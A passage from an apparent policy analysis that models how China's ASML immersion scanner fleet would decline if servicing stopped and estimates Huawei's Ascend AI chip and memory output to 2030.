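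Some buyers may also have used front companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on toolmakers' sales to China, found that Chinese companies used "entity obfuscation" to get American technology they couldn't legally buy. Spare parts are much easier to move this way than a 50-ton scanner. The MATCH Act's countrywide controls would make front companies in China useless for getting the parts they covered, so smugglers would need buyers in third countries.

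### Which parts keep

ASML doesn't publish shelf lives for its modules. The table gives rough judgements from the way such materials usually behave.

| Part | How well it keeps | Main problem in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon, quartz and ceramic parts for etching machines | Many years | Breakage |
| Wafer stages and motors | Years, if clean and dry | Cables and hoses stiffen |
| Circuit boards | Several years | Capacitors and batteries age; old boards may not match newer software |
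| Lens elements and laser optics | Years, in dry and very clean containers | Moisture and contamination damage coatings |
| Laser chambers | Probably years if new and sealed | Leaks; in used chambers, moist air reacts with fluoride dust |
| Seals, hoses and adhesives | A few years at most | Rubber hardens and glue weakens |
| Laser gas containing fluorine | Roughly one or two years | Fluorine reacts with the cylinder |
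| Calibration data | Poorly | The machine changes, so the data go out of date |

The parts that deteriorate fastest in storage are mostly ones that Chinese companies could supply. These companies can make seals and mix gases, though they might need several attempts to find a seal that doesn't shed particles. The expensive modules that only ASML and its suppliers make tend to store fairly well. A fab with enough money and warning could therefore stockpile most of what it couldn't replace. The main exception is calibration.

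### A small model of cannibalisation

Cannibalisation means taking parts from one machine to keep others running. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 identical scanners, each machine has three critical modules that nobody in China can make or repair. Each year, 10% of the wafer stages, 5% of the sensor units and 5% of the immersion hoods fail. These rates are invented because real ones aren't public.

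If fabs retire a scanner whenever one of its modules fails, the three rates add up to 20% a year:

scanners running after t years = 100 × e^(−0.20t)

About 55 are left after three years. But every retired machine still contains two good modules. A scanner with a dead stage can give its sensor unit to one machine and its hood to another. If fabs pool parts in this way, the fleet shrinks only as fast as the stages fail:

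scanners running after t years = 100 × e^(−0.10t)

About 74 scanners still work after three years. By then 26 stages have failed, leaving 26 scanners idle. Sensor units and hoods from the idle scanners have replaced the 13 of each that failed in other scanners, and 13 of each remain as spares.

New spares delay the decline. The full fleet of 100 scanners uses 10 stages, 5 sensor units and 5 hoods a year, so a stock of 20 stages, 10 sensor units and 10 hoods keeps them all running for two years.

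| Scanners running | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spares, no pooling | 82 | 67 | 55 | 37 |
| No spares, parts pooled | 90 | 82 | 74 | 61 |
| Two years of spares, no pooling | 100 | 100 | 82 | 55 |
| Two years of spares, parts pooled | 100 | 100 | 90 | 74 |

If a fab spent its whole budget on 40 spare stages, a pooled fleet would have 86 scanners running after three years, slightly fewer than with the balanced stock. After five years it would have 78, slightly more, because sensor units and hoods, which fail half as often as stages, would limit the number running.

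Pooling parts saves more machines when many different modules fail at similar rates. If each scanner had ten critical modules that each failed at 5% a year, 22 of 100 scanners would still work after three years without pooling, and 86 would with it. Pooling saves none if all the failures are in the same module, because every idle machine then lacks the same part.

### How realistic the assumptions are

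The model assumes that modules are interchangeable, that they survive removal, and that somebody can recalibrate the scanner afterwards.

Most of the 270 NXT:1980i scanners could plausibly share parts. Sharing is a bigger problem for the 28 newest machines, which may be the ones fabs most want for their finest layers. If the six scanners at the top of the range can't share parts with the 22 NXT:2050i machines, a single broken stage could put one of the six out of service.

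Scanners with dead stages supply twice as many sensor units and hoods as the fleet needs, so engineers could ruin up to half of them during removal and still have about 74 scanners running after three years. Even if each of the roughly ten transplants a year took a month, the fleet would lose less than 1% of its machine time.

Recalibration matters more, because if fabs couldn't recalibrate a scanner with a transplanted module, cannibalisation would be useless and the fleet would fall towards 55. A partly successful recalibration might leave a scanner running but printing less accurately. The NXT:1980i is rated at 2.5 nm for overlay between different machines, so it has little accuracy to spare in multipatterning. The model would still count a less accurate scanner as running, even if the fab could use it only for coarser layers.

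In the model, it wouldn't matter much if rival chipmakers refused to share parts. A company with dozens of identical scanners could pool parts among its own machines, and its fleet would shrink at about the same rate as a fleet pooled nationally. A company with only three or four scanners would depend much more on luck.

### Sacrificing some scanners, and the problem of lasers

Fabs could strip working scanners for parts as well as broken ones. China uses immersion scanners for memory and older kinds of processors as well as for 7 nm-class chips. If the government wanted to protect 7 nm-class production above all, it could keep 100 scanners running and shut down the other 243 for parts.

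At the failure rates in the model, those 100 scanners would need 10 stages a year, so the donors would hold enough for 24 years. Even if only one donor in four yielded a usable stage, the supply would last six years. But China would lose most of its output of other chips that need immersion scanners, including memory for AI accelerators. The owners seem more likely to strip only a few dozen of the oldest machines.

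Donor machines would help much less with lasers. In the model, a module is equally likely to fail in any year, which may be roughly right for electronics and accidental damage. But a laser chamber wears out after a certain number of pulses, so one taken from a donor has only part of its life left. Suppose all 343 lasers need new modules every 12 months, and the current modules are on average halfway through that period. Together they have about 2,060 months of use left, enough to run the whole fleet for six months or 100 scanners for about 20 months.

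The fabs could keep their scanners working longer by running lasers past their service dates or printing fewer wafers. Without new modules, though, even a well-protected group of 100 scanners might be in serious trouble within two or three years, despite hundreds of good stages still in storage.

Patel and colleagues expected trouble sooner, writing in 2024 that a ban on selling or servicing equipment with any American content could leave existing fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". They didn't explain the figure. Six months would be plausible for lasers if the fabs had no modules in stock and kept every scanner running at full speed. It is harder to reconcile with their account of Chinese companies buying ahead of controls and storing machines in warehouses.

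### Chinese lasers and copied parts

Local repair slows the decline only if it can fix the part in shortest supply. In the pooled fleet, repairing sensor units and hoods locally would not keep any more scanners running, because the idle machines already supply more than enough of both. Repairing half of the broken stages would raise the number of scanners running after three years from 74 to 86. In the real fleet, the laser module would probably be the scarcest part at first.

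ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing RSLaser could supply replacement light sources for ASML's scanners, but gives no example of an RSLaser source running on an immersion scanner in a production fab. The laser is a separate unit, so a Chinese company could replace all of it without copying the internal design of Cymer's. The new laser would still have to produce the same very narrow band of wavelengths and work with ASML's control software, which sets when it fires and how much energy it delivers.

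A laser that fired 4,000 pulses a second instead of 6,000 would still be useful, because the scanner could move the wafer more slowly under the light and deliver the same dose. The fab would finish fewer wafers, but they could be just as good. A laser that emitted too broad a range of wavelengths would be a worse problem, because it would blur the finest patterns however slowly the wafer moved.

Worn laser chambers could also be rebuilt with new electrodes and windows. This may be easier than designing a laser, because the housing and most other parts already exist. A rebuilt chamber might not last as long as an original, but even half the normal life would help a fab with no other source of chambers.

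ChinaTalk says that unauthorised sellers of machine parts are "rampant" in the chip industry. Someone leaks a design, and an unauthorised company begins making the part. This probably works best for parts that a good machine shop can copy from a drawing, such as brackets, valves and chamber linings. To copy a lens element, a manufacturer needs the right glass and a way to polish and measure it, as well as the drawing.

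### Engineers outside ASML

The best evidence that Chinese fabs could refit critical modules comes from upgrades they have already made. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which summarises a Financial Times report, SMIC and other advanced chipmakers have bought wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems on secondary markets. Some parts came from scanners that their owners had dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the purchased parts without ASML's help.

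The fabs did this because export rules let ASML maintain their scanners but not make upgrades that improve performance beyond narrow limits. Upgrading a scanner is very similar to the repair work a fab would need after a cut-off. An engineer who can fit a better stage to an old scanner, and get it to print more accurately, can probably also replace a broken stage.

However, the report omits the most useful numbers: how many scanners the engineers upgraded, how often they failed, and how accurately the machines printed afterwards. ASML was also still maintaining the scanners, so the engineers could choose when to make an upgrade and leave other faults to the manufacturer, whereas after a cut-off they would have to deal with whatever broke.

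The supply of second-hand modules might also run out. Few chipmakers are likely to scrap immersion scanners while demand for chips is high, and a service cut-off would make exporters more cautious. According to Tom's Hardware, officials struggle to distinguish an ordinary replacement part from an upgrade. A complete ban would remove that difficulty by making both illegal, but customs officers would still have to find the parts.

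Besides these independent engineers, fabs could hire most of ASML's own field service engineers in China. ChinaTalk expects them to earn premium salaries. It would be harder to replace the help with unusual faults that they now get from the Netherlands.

Shanghai Aishengna, the toolmaker that @lithos_graphein expects to take over the servicing, is another source of skilled people. TrendForce, citing Reuters, says Aishengna has taken in teams from several Chinese lithography companies and leads China's effort to build its own immersion scanners. But it has much more experience building scanners than keeping another company's running at full speed, and the two jobs require different skills.

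Etching and deposition machines would be easier to maintain. Patel and colleagues report that fabs often place a Chinese machine next to a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that the Chinese toolmaker can calibrate its machine against the foreign one. The fabs therefore have detailed records of how the foreign machines behave when they are working well. After a cut-off, engineers could compare a drifting foreign machine with those records, or move its work to the Chinese machine beside it.

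### Lenses, stages and software

McGuire gives the strongest general argument against local repair. He writes that a defect the size of a bacterium in a scanner's lens would destroy the image, and that the machine keeps the wafer and the pattern plate aligned within a few nanometres while both move at high speed. These examples show why China can't easily build a scanner, but they are weaker evidence that it can't maintain one, because a technician can replace a stage with a genuine spare without knowing how to manufacture it.

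Once genuine spares run out, the problem is manufacturing replacements. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, China can expand 7 nm-class production only with good enough deep-ultraviolet scanners of its own or with imports that the Dutch government controls. Companies could copy some parts before anyone in China can build such a scanner, since a fab with a broken sensor needs only the sensor. But stages and lenses are among the parts that make a scanner hard to build, so substitutes for them may arrive last.

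Taking apart an original machine helps engineers copy it only up to a point. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) discusses those limits for ASML's most advanced machines. They also apply to immersion scanners, which China has been able to examine for more than a decade. An engineer can measure the shape of a finished lens, but that doesn't reveal how Zeiss polished it or corrected small errors in the glass.

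Lenses age slowly and more than half of the Chinese fleet may be nearly new, so a lens shortage would probably not limit the fleet for several years. Stages are a more serious risk because they can fail suddenly, but donor machines could supply replacements for some time if engineers could calibrate them.

Calibration depends heavily on software, and the evidence is mixed on whether Chinese fabs can do it without ASML. Huxiu says they still rely on ASML to calibrate core modules and solve difficult faults, and it expects problems to build up gradually as the machines age. The independent engineers in the Financial Times report apparently did at least some of this calibration, though ASML's software may still have been working normally on the rest of the machine.

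Chinese engineers also have some experience of getting around software restrictions. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted software that could unlock scanners for use in multipatterning. The American Enterprise Institute says Chinese engineers reportedly kept developing their own ways of making 7 nm-class chips with older ASML machines. Unlocking a function that already exists is easier than writing a program to align a new stage to within a nanometre. But fabs might not have to write that program from scratch if copies of ASML's service software remained in China and still ran without ASML's permission.

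## China's AI chip output while servicing continues

The number of AI chips China would lose to a service cut-off depends on how many it would have made without one. Most of those chips would be Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI chip production, measured in computing power.

Some published figures for Ascend production count logic dies, and others count finished accelerators. SMIC and Taiwan's TSMC make the logic dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. A packaging company then joins them to memory to make an accelerator. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main model in 2025, and the newer Ascend 950 each contain two logic dies, so a million dies make at most half a million of these accelerators.

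### Accelerators with Taiwanese dies in 2025

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 accelerators in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024. The 2025 total included 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, an older model with one logic die instead of two, the year's output would use about 1.46 million dies.

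Most of the dies came from Taiwan. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million of them for Huawei, which got around American export controls by ordering through a shell company. The American Enterprise Institute also says most of Huawei's 2025 accelerators used dies from TSMC wafers. The figure of 800,000 is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese fabs could make that year.

Other estimates for 2025 are much lower. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) cites 200,000 from the US Commerce Department and 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. A Bloomberg report in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, gives 200,000 910Cs for sale and about 100,000 for Huawei's own cloud business. The Commerce Department estimated what China would make, so its figure may exclude accelerators with TSMC dies.

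McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025. The firm's published figure for that year was 805,000. It did forecast 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026, and it assumed Huawei would have only Chinese-made memory.

### How many in 2026

According to Gulf News, Huawei planned to produce 1.6 million dies in 2026, up from at most 1 million in 2025. That would be enough for 800,000 two-die accelerators. Patel and colleagues' report also gives a figure of 1.6 million, but for the number of 910Cs that China's stockpile of foreign memory could supply.

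Huawei seems to have raised its plans since then. In March 2026, RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that Huawei intended to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that year. That model alone would use 1.5 million dies. Epoch AI's median estimate for all models is 1.5 million accelerators, which it breaks down by the memory they use.

| Model | Memory | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
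| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth, made in China | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth, smuggled | 80,000 |

The figures for the 950DT look high. Huawei didn't plan to release it until the last quarter of 2026, and Gulf News gives a target of only 100,000. On 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own memory without naming the source. With 100,000 950DTs instead of 320,000, Epoch AI's total would fall to about 1.3 million.

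| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Accelerators; only Chinese memory in 2026 |
| Gulf News, from Bloomberg | Up to 1 million | 1.6 million | Logic dies |
| McGuire, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | Accelerators |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | Accelerators, on deliberately generous assumptions |
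| American Enterprise Institute, April 2026 | 800,000 | 1.6 million | Accelerators in 2025, logic dies in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Accelerators, half of them with slower memory |

The lowest and highest figures for 2026 differ mainly because Patel and colleagues left out foreign memory and slower memory. Yield and packaging losses explain less of the gap. Epoch AI takes its figures for the memory stockpile and future Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement on 2025 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

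### Wafer capacity at SMIC and Huawei

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm-class and finer by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this conservative. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put the whole country's output much lower, at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). China reportedly aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some sources mentioned a government target of another 500,000 by 2030.

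Idle machines probably don't explain the gap between 20,000 and 45,000. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, although that rate covers the whole company. SemiAnalysis may have counted machines that SMIC had installed but not yet brought into production.

Huawei is also building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these could together outproduce SMIC by 2026, but there is little sign that they have. In February, TrendForce described one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for development and pilot lines, and said another, Dongguan Guangmao, was still aiming to make chips finer than 10 nm. In August, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry, or contract chipmaker.

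The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects SMIC to make at most 18,000 AI chip wafers a month by 2027 because of poor yields, Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. This forecast doesn't necessarily conflict with a total capacity of 80,000, because SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors on its 7 nm-class lines.

### How many accelerators a wafer yields

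Epoch AI's worked example allows a rough calculation of SMIC's yields. It assumes a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm². In the simple yield model used earlier, that means a defect density of

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 per cm²

The table applies this density to Huawei's AI dies, along with Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of packages work.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
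|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | About 665 mm² | About 400 mm² |
| Dies on a wafer, before defects | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Finished accelerators per wafer | 6 | 20 |

Huawei more than tripled the number of accelerators it could get from a wafer by using smaller dies in the 950 than in the 910C. Forecasters who agree on SMIC's capacity will therefore reach very different totals if some assume 910Cs and others assume 950s.

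Actual yields could be lower. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm-class process. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 on its N+3 process, but TrendForce described the older N+2 as China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process.

Even so, AI chips take few wafers to make. At 20 accelerators per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 4,400 wafers a month. Halving the yield would raise that to about 9,000, still less than half of the 20,000 in Nikkei's report. Phone chips may take more. If Huawei sold 40 million phones a year, each with a chip the size of the Kirin 9020, those chips would take about 10,000 wafers a month.

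### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic dies. It feeds data to a processor much faster than ordinary memory. Large AI models spend much of their time moving data, so an accelerator with slow memory is often idle.

China has relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimate that it bought 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Seven million of Samsung's stacks arrived in the month between the US announcing export controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. Each Huawei 910C chip uses eight stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

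Some HBM still reaches China illegally. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes intermediaries in third countries that ship it inside partly assembled modules. Chinese companies then remove the memory and attach it to their own processors. Epoch AI estimates the volume from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative.

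CXMT, the memory maker, is the main Chinese alternative. Wang and colleagues estimate how many of its wafers go into HBM:

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70% of those survive stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM, because a wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as much data and earned a higher margin in 2026. CXMT's share offering prospectus doesn't mention HBM.

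Huawei responded with the 950PR. Epoch AI infers that the chip uses memory similar to the kind in phones, based on a purported photograph and the chip's low bandwidth, which is half that of the 910C. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* calls this memory HBM, but Epoch AI's explanation fits the bandwidth better. Huawei sells the chip mainly for processing users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed than generating the answers does.

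### Which limit binds first

Huawei needs logic dies, memory and packaging for every accelerator, so the scarcest of them sets its output:

accelerators = smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator, memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, packages) × packaging yield

Memory almost certainly limits the output of accelerators with HBM. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, compared with about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Making 5 million would require better yields than those in the table above, but even a fifth of that would exceed the memory supply. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion through 2028, but this is weaker support than it seems because its model assumes that HBM is the limit and doesn't calculate SMIC's output separately.

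Packaging seems a less serious limit because China has large, experienced packaging companies, such as JCET and Tongfu. Packaging losses could still grow as Huawei puts more silicon into each accelerator.

The American Enterprise Institute considers logic dies, rather than memory, the most consequential bottleneck and the hardest to overcome. That may be true over a decade, but it doesn't mean Huawei is short of dies now. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design, but this doesn't settle how it compares with memory. TrendForce has also warned that SMIC's limited capacity could hold back Cambricon, one of Huawei's Chinese rivals.

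The 950PR needs no HBM, so something else must limit its output, such as customer demand, the general memory shortage or SMIC's wafer supply. Weak demand is unlikely to be the reason, because Huawei said in September that supply couldn't keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

A loss of lithography capacity at SMIC would therefore not reduce China's output of HBM accelerators at first, but it might reduce the number of 950PRs. Huawei could avoid that reduction by making fewer phone chips. It may also have logic dies in storage, since Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more of them in 2025 than Huawei had memory for.

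CXMT also uses immersion scanners, so a service cut-off could reduce the supply of memory. But Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and HBM needs less than a tenth of those wafers. If the government insisted, CXMT could protect its HBM output by making less memory for phones and computers.

Any loss would also take time to appear. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months at TSMC. On that schedule, accelerators that Huawei finishes in December 2026 would have started as wafers in April.

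### Compared with output elsewhere

Counting accelerators makes China look closer to the United States than it is, because Nvidia's are much more powerful. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, with the same peak computing speed. An Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8:

(1.07 million × 0.5) + (0.43 million × 0.8) ≈ 0.88 million

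Nvidia's output for 2026 is 23 million on the same scale, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much. The weaker 950 is a better use of SMIC's wafers, because with the yields above, a wafer of 950s provides about twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

| Year | Chinese output as a share | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 5% | Nvidia | McGuire, high case |
| 2026 | Just under 4%, at most 6% | Nvidia | Epoch AI |
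| 2027 | 1–2% | Nvidia | McGuire, median and high cases |
| 2028 | About 1%, with only Chinese HBM | Nvidia | Epoch AI |

Estimates that include other American companies are lower. In an estimate cited by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. At Epoch AI's ratio of 6.75 Ascend 950s to one B300, Huawei's range equals 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s, so the Institute for Progress also assumed fewer chips. The American Enterprise Institute likewise puts China at 1 to 2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry.

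All these comparisons use peak speeds. Huawei probably gets less out of its chips in practice because its software is less mature. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, against about 80% on paper. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, where Epoch AI expects its 2028 output to be 3.2% of Nvidia's even if it uses only Chinese HBM.

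### Forecasts to 2030

McGuire assumes Huawei will make 2 million accelerators in 2027 in his median case and 4 million in his high case. New models should also be more powerful. Peddie reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, which would put its release in early 2027. But an earlier release won't increase the supply of memory.

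Epoch AI expects output of about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. Smuggled memory and more chips like the 950PR would add to that. Epoch AI's rough scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million, or 12 to 18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. This scenario assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million estimate that Epoch AI also cites. It also depends on the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications.

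Banks forecast revenue rather than computing power. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in China in 2026 and about $58 billion in 2030, or 86% of a $67 billion market, according to Wccftech. Revenue would less than triple, while Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 has 14 to 20 times as much computing power from Huawei alone. The two forecasts are compatible only if the price of computing power falls by at least 80%. Bernstein is far more optimistic and expects Chinese companies to be able to supply $91 billion of AI chips by 2028, according to a forum post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*.

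The main limit on output could shift from memory to logic before 2030. The table shows the estimated number of 7 nm-class wafers Huawei would need, based on the yield and die size of the Ascend 950. The estimate for 2030 also includes the 20% increase in transistor density that Epoch AI expects from SMIC's next process.

| Year | Output | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.07 million Ascend 950s | About 4,400 |
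| 2028 | 1 million H100-equivalents | About 8,000 |
| 2030 | 12–18 million H100-equivalents | About 80,000–120,000 |

In 2028 Huawei would still need only a tenth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027. In the 2030 scenario, it would need all of that capacity or more. Better yields or chip designs could considerably reduce the capacity it needs, and doubling the yield would halve it. But if China solves its memory shortage, it will lose far more computing power with each lost wafer in 2030 than in 2027.

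## AI chip output to 2030 if servicing stopped

Huawei's AI chips take up only a small part of China's lithography capacity. About a dozen of the country's estimated 343 immersion scanners could print all the AI dies China needs for 2026. In theory, China could lose most of its scanners and still make as many AI chips as it does now. Reaching the output that forecasters expect for 2030 would be much harder. How well SMIC's own scanners hold up matters more than the national total.

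### Published models

The most detailed forecasts of Chinese AI chip output assume that the machines keep working. Patel and colleagues calculate how many Ascend dies SMIC could make if it gave Huawei a larger or smaller share of its advanced capacity. They conclude that Ascend needs at most 20,000 wafers a month, and that this would produce "millions" of dies a month. They probably meant millions a year, because only about 80 Ascend 910C dies fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers would carry 1.6 million dies even if every one worked. At the yields estimated earlier, 20,000 wafers a month would provide about 3.4 million working dies a year.

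Forecasts that do consider a cut-off expect it to set back Chinese chipmaking but don't estimate by how much. CNAS expects the decline of the scanner fleet to help democratic countries keep their lead in computing power. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary critical of the MATCH Act, expects an abrupt end to sales or servicing to degrade production at the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, by the policy consultancy Capstone, predicts that a well-enforced export ban on new immersion scanners would "effectively cripple" China's ability to make leading-edge logic chips at scale, but this prediction doesn't cover scanners already installed.

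### Three rates of decline

Without a measured failure rate, three assumed rates can show how much the rate affects chip output. If the president signed the MATCH Act in December 2026, servicing could stop around mid-2027. The original bill could have taken as long as the House committee's 240-day version, because it allowed a 90-day waiver on top of its 150-day deadline, according to FAI's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control* (2026).

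The number of scanners left after t years is

scanners = 343 × (1 − share lost each year)^t

| End of year | Slow: a twentieth lost each year | Medium: a fifth | Fast: half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 334 | 307 | 243 |
| 2028 | 318 | 245 | 121 |
| 2029 | 302 | 196 | 61 |
| 2030 | 287 | 157 | 30 |

The slow decline is roughly what Fouquet's forecast implies, with other technicians taking over and a few machines failing for good. The medium decline matches the earlier cannibalisation model when fabs have no spares and don't pool parts. The fast decline is a plausible reading of CNAS's "significantly degrade". The experts ChinaTalk cites expect a worse decline than any of these, with no working scanners by mid-2028.

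A real fleet wouldn't decline this smoothly, because a stock of laser modules could delay most of the losses. The cut-off could also start later if Congress leaves the bill until 2027, as IO+ reported it might. If it began in January 2028, the fleet at the end of 2030 would be 294, 176 or 43 scanners, depending on which of the three rates applied. The later start changes the result much less than the choice of rate does.

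### How many scanners AI chips need

The number of scanners that AI chips occupy depends on four quantities:

scanners = (dies needed ÷ working dies per wafer) × exposures per wafer ÷ exposures per scanner per year

Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. As a first illustration, if each wafer yields 20 working dies and needs 60 immersion exposures, Huawei would need 80,000 wafers and 4.8 million exposures. Four scanners could do this in a year if each made 1.2 million exposures.

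Published figures can replace some of those assumptions. Epoch AI's die sizes and phone-chip yield imply about 50 working dies per wafer for the Ascend 950 and 14 for the older 910C. The American Enterprise Institute writes that a 7 nm-class chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab without extreme-ultraviolet machines needs two or four exposures for about a dozen of them. That makes 92 to 116 exposures per wafer. The institute also gives each scanner a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million exposures a year, or 275 wafers an hour without stopping. Half of that, 1.2 million, is a cautious assumption that leaves time for repairs, test wafers and reprinting.

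| 1.6 million dies for | Wafers | Scanners at the ceiling, 92 exposures | Scanners at half speed, 116 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 32,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Ascend 910C | 114,000 | 4 | 11 |

Even the highest result is about 3% of the fleet. It is probably too high, because it assumes that immersion scanners print every layer, but fabs print many of the coarse layers on older dry machines.

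The same method gives very different answers for later years. Using the cautious assumptions (116 exposures and half speed), the baseline output described earlier would need these numbers of scanners:

| Year | 7 nm-class wafers per month for Huawei's AI chips | Scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Ascend 950s only | 4,400 | 5 |
| 2028 | 8,000 | 9 |
| 2030 | 80,000–120,000 | 93–139 |

With only Chinese memory, AI chip output in 2028 would still be so small that even the fast decline would leave 13 times as many scanners as Huawei needed. By the end of 2030, the fast decline would leave less than a third of the scanners required for the low end of Epoch AI's scenario. The medium decline would leave 157 scanners, which would be enough only if most of them were used to make AI chips.

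### Could 90 scanners print several million wafers?

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafers. It doesn't say over what period. Its own inputs give a somewhat lower figure for one year:

90 × 2.4 million ÷ 92 to 116 ≈ 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers

This assumes every machine runs at its maximum speed. At half speed, output would be 0.9 to 1.2 million. Output could reach the estimated "several million" a year if dry scanners print many of the layers. With 60 immersion exposures per wafer, for example, the maximum rises to 3.6 million. Otherwise, the estimate makes sense only as a total over two or more years.

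The error, if it is one, doesn't affect the think tank's main conclusion. Even 0.9 million wafers a year would be about 78,000 a month, close to the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC's whole advanced capacity in 2027. A year's wafers could hold tens of millions of working Ascend 950 dies, so China's existing scanners can easily print 1.6 million dies a year, provided they stay in good condition and the rest of the fab keeps up.

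### SMIC's scanners and everyone else's

The national scanner count is a poor guide to AI chip output because not every Chinese scanner can be used to print AI dies. Most of the 343 belong to fabs that make memory or older kinds of logic chip. A memory fab can't easily switch to making processors, because its process recipes, mix of machines and staff experience are different.

SMIC's advanced lines have far fewer scanners. Nikkei's sources put China's 7 nm-class output at under 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, while Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity would be 60,000 a month that year. Under the cautious assumptions above, those figures imply about 23 and 70 scanners, respectively. The next table shows output if SMIC's scanners fail at the national rate, nobody adds more, and SMIC uses every 7 nm-class wafer for Ascend 950s. Output is in H100-equivalents, at about ten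 per wafer.

| Decline | 7 nm-class wafers per month, end of 2030 | AI output per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000–60,000 | 2.4–7.2 million |
| Slow | 17,000–50,000 | 2.0–6.0 million |
| Medium | 9,000–27,000 | 1.1–3.3 million |
| Fast | 1,800–5,300 | 0.2–0.6 million |

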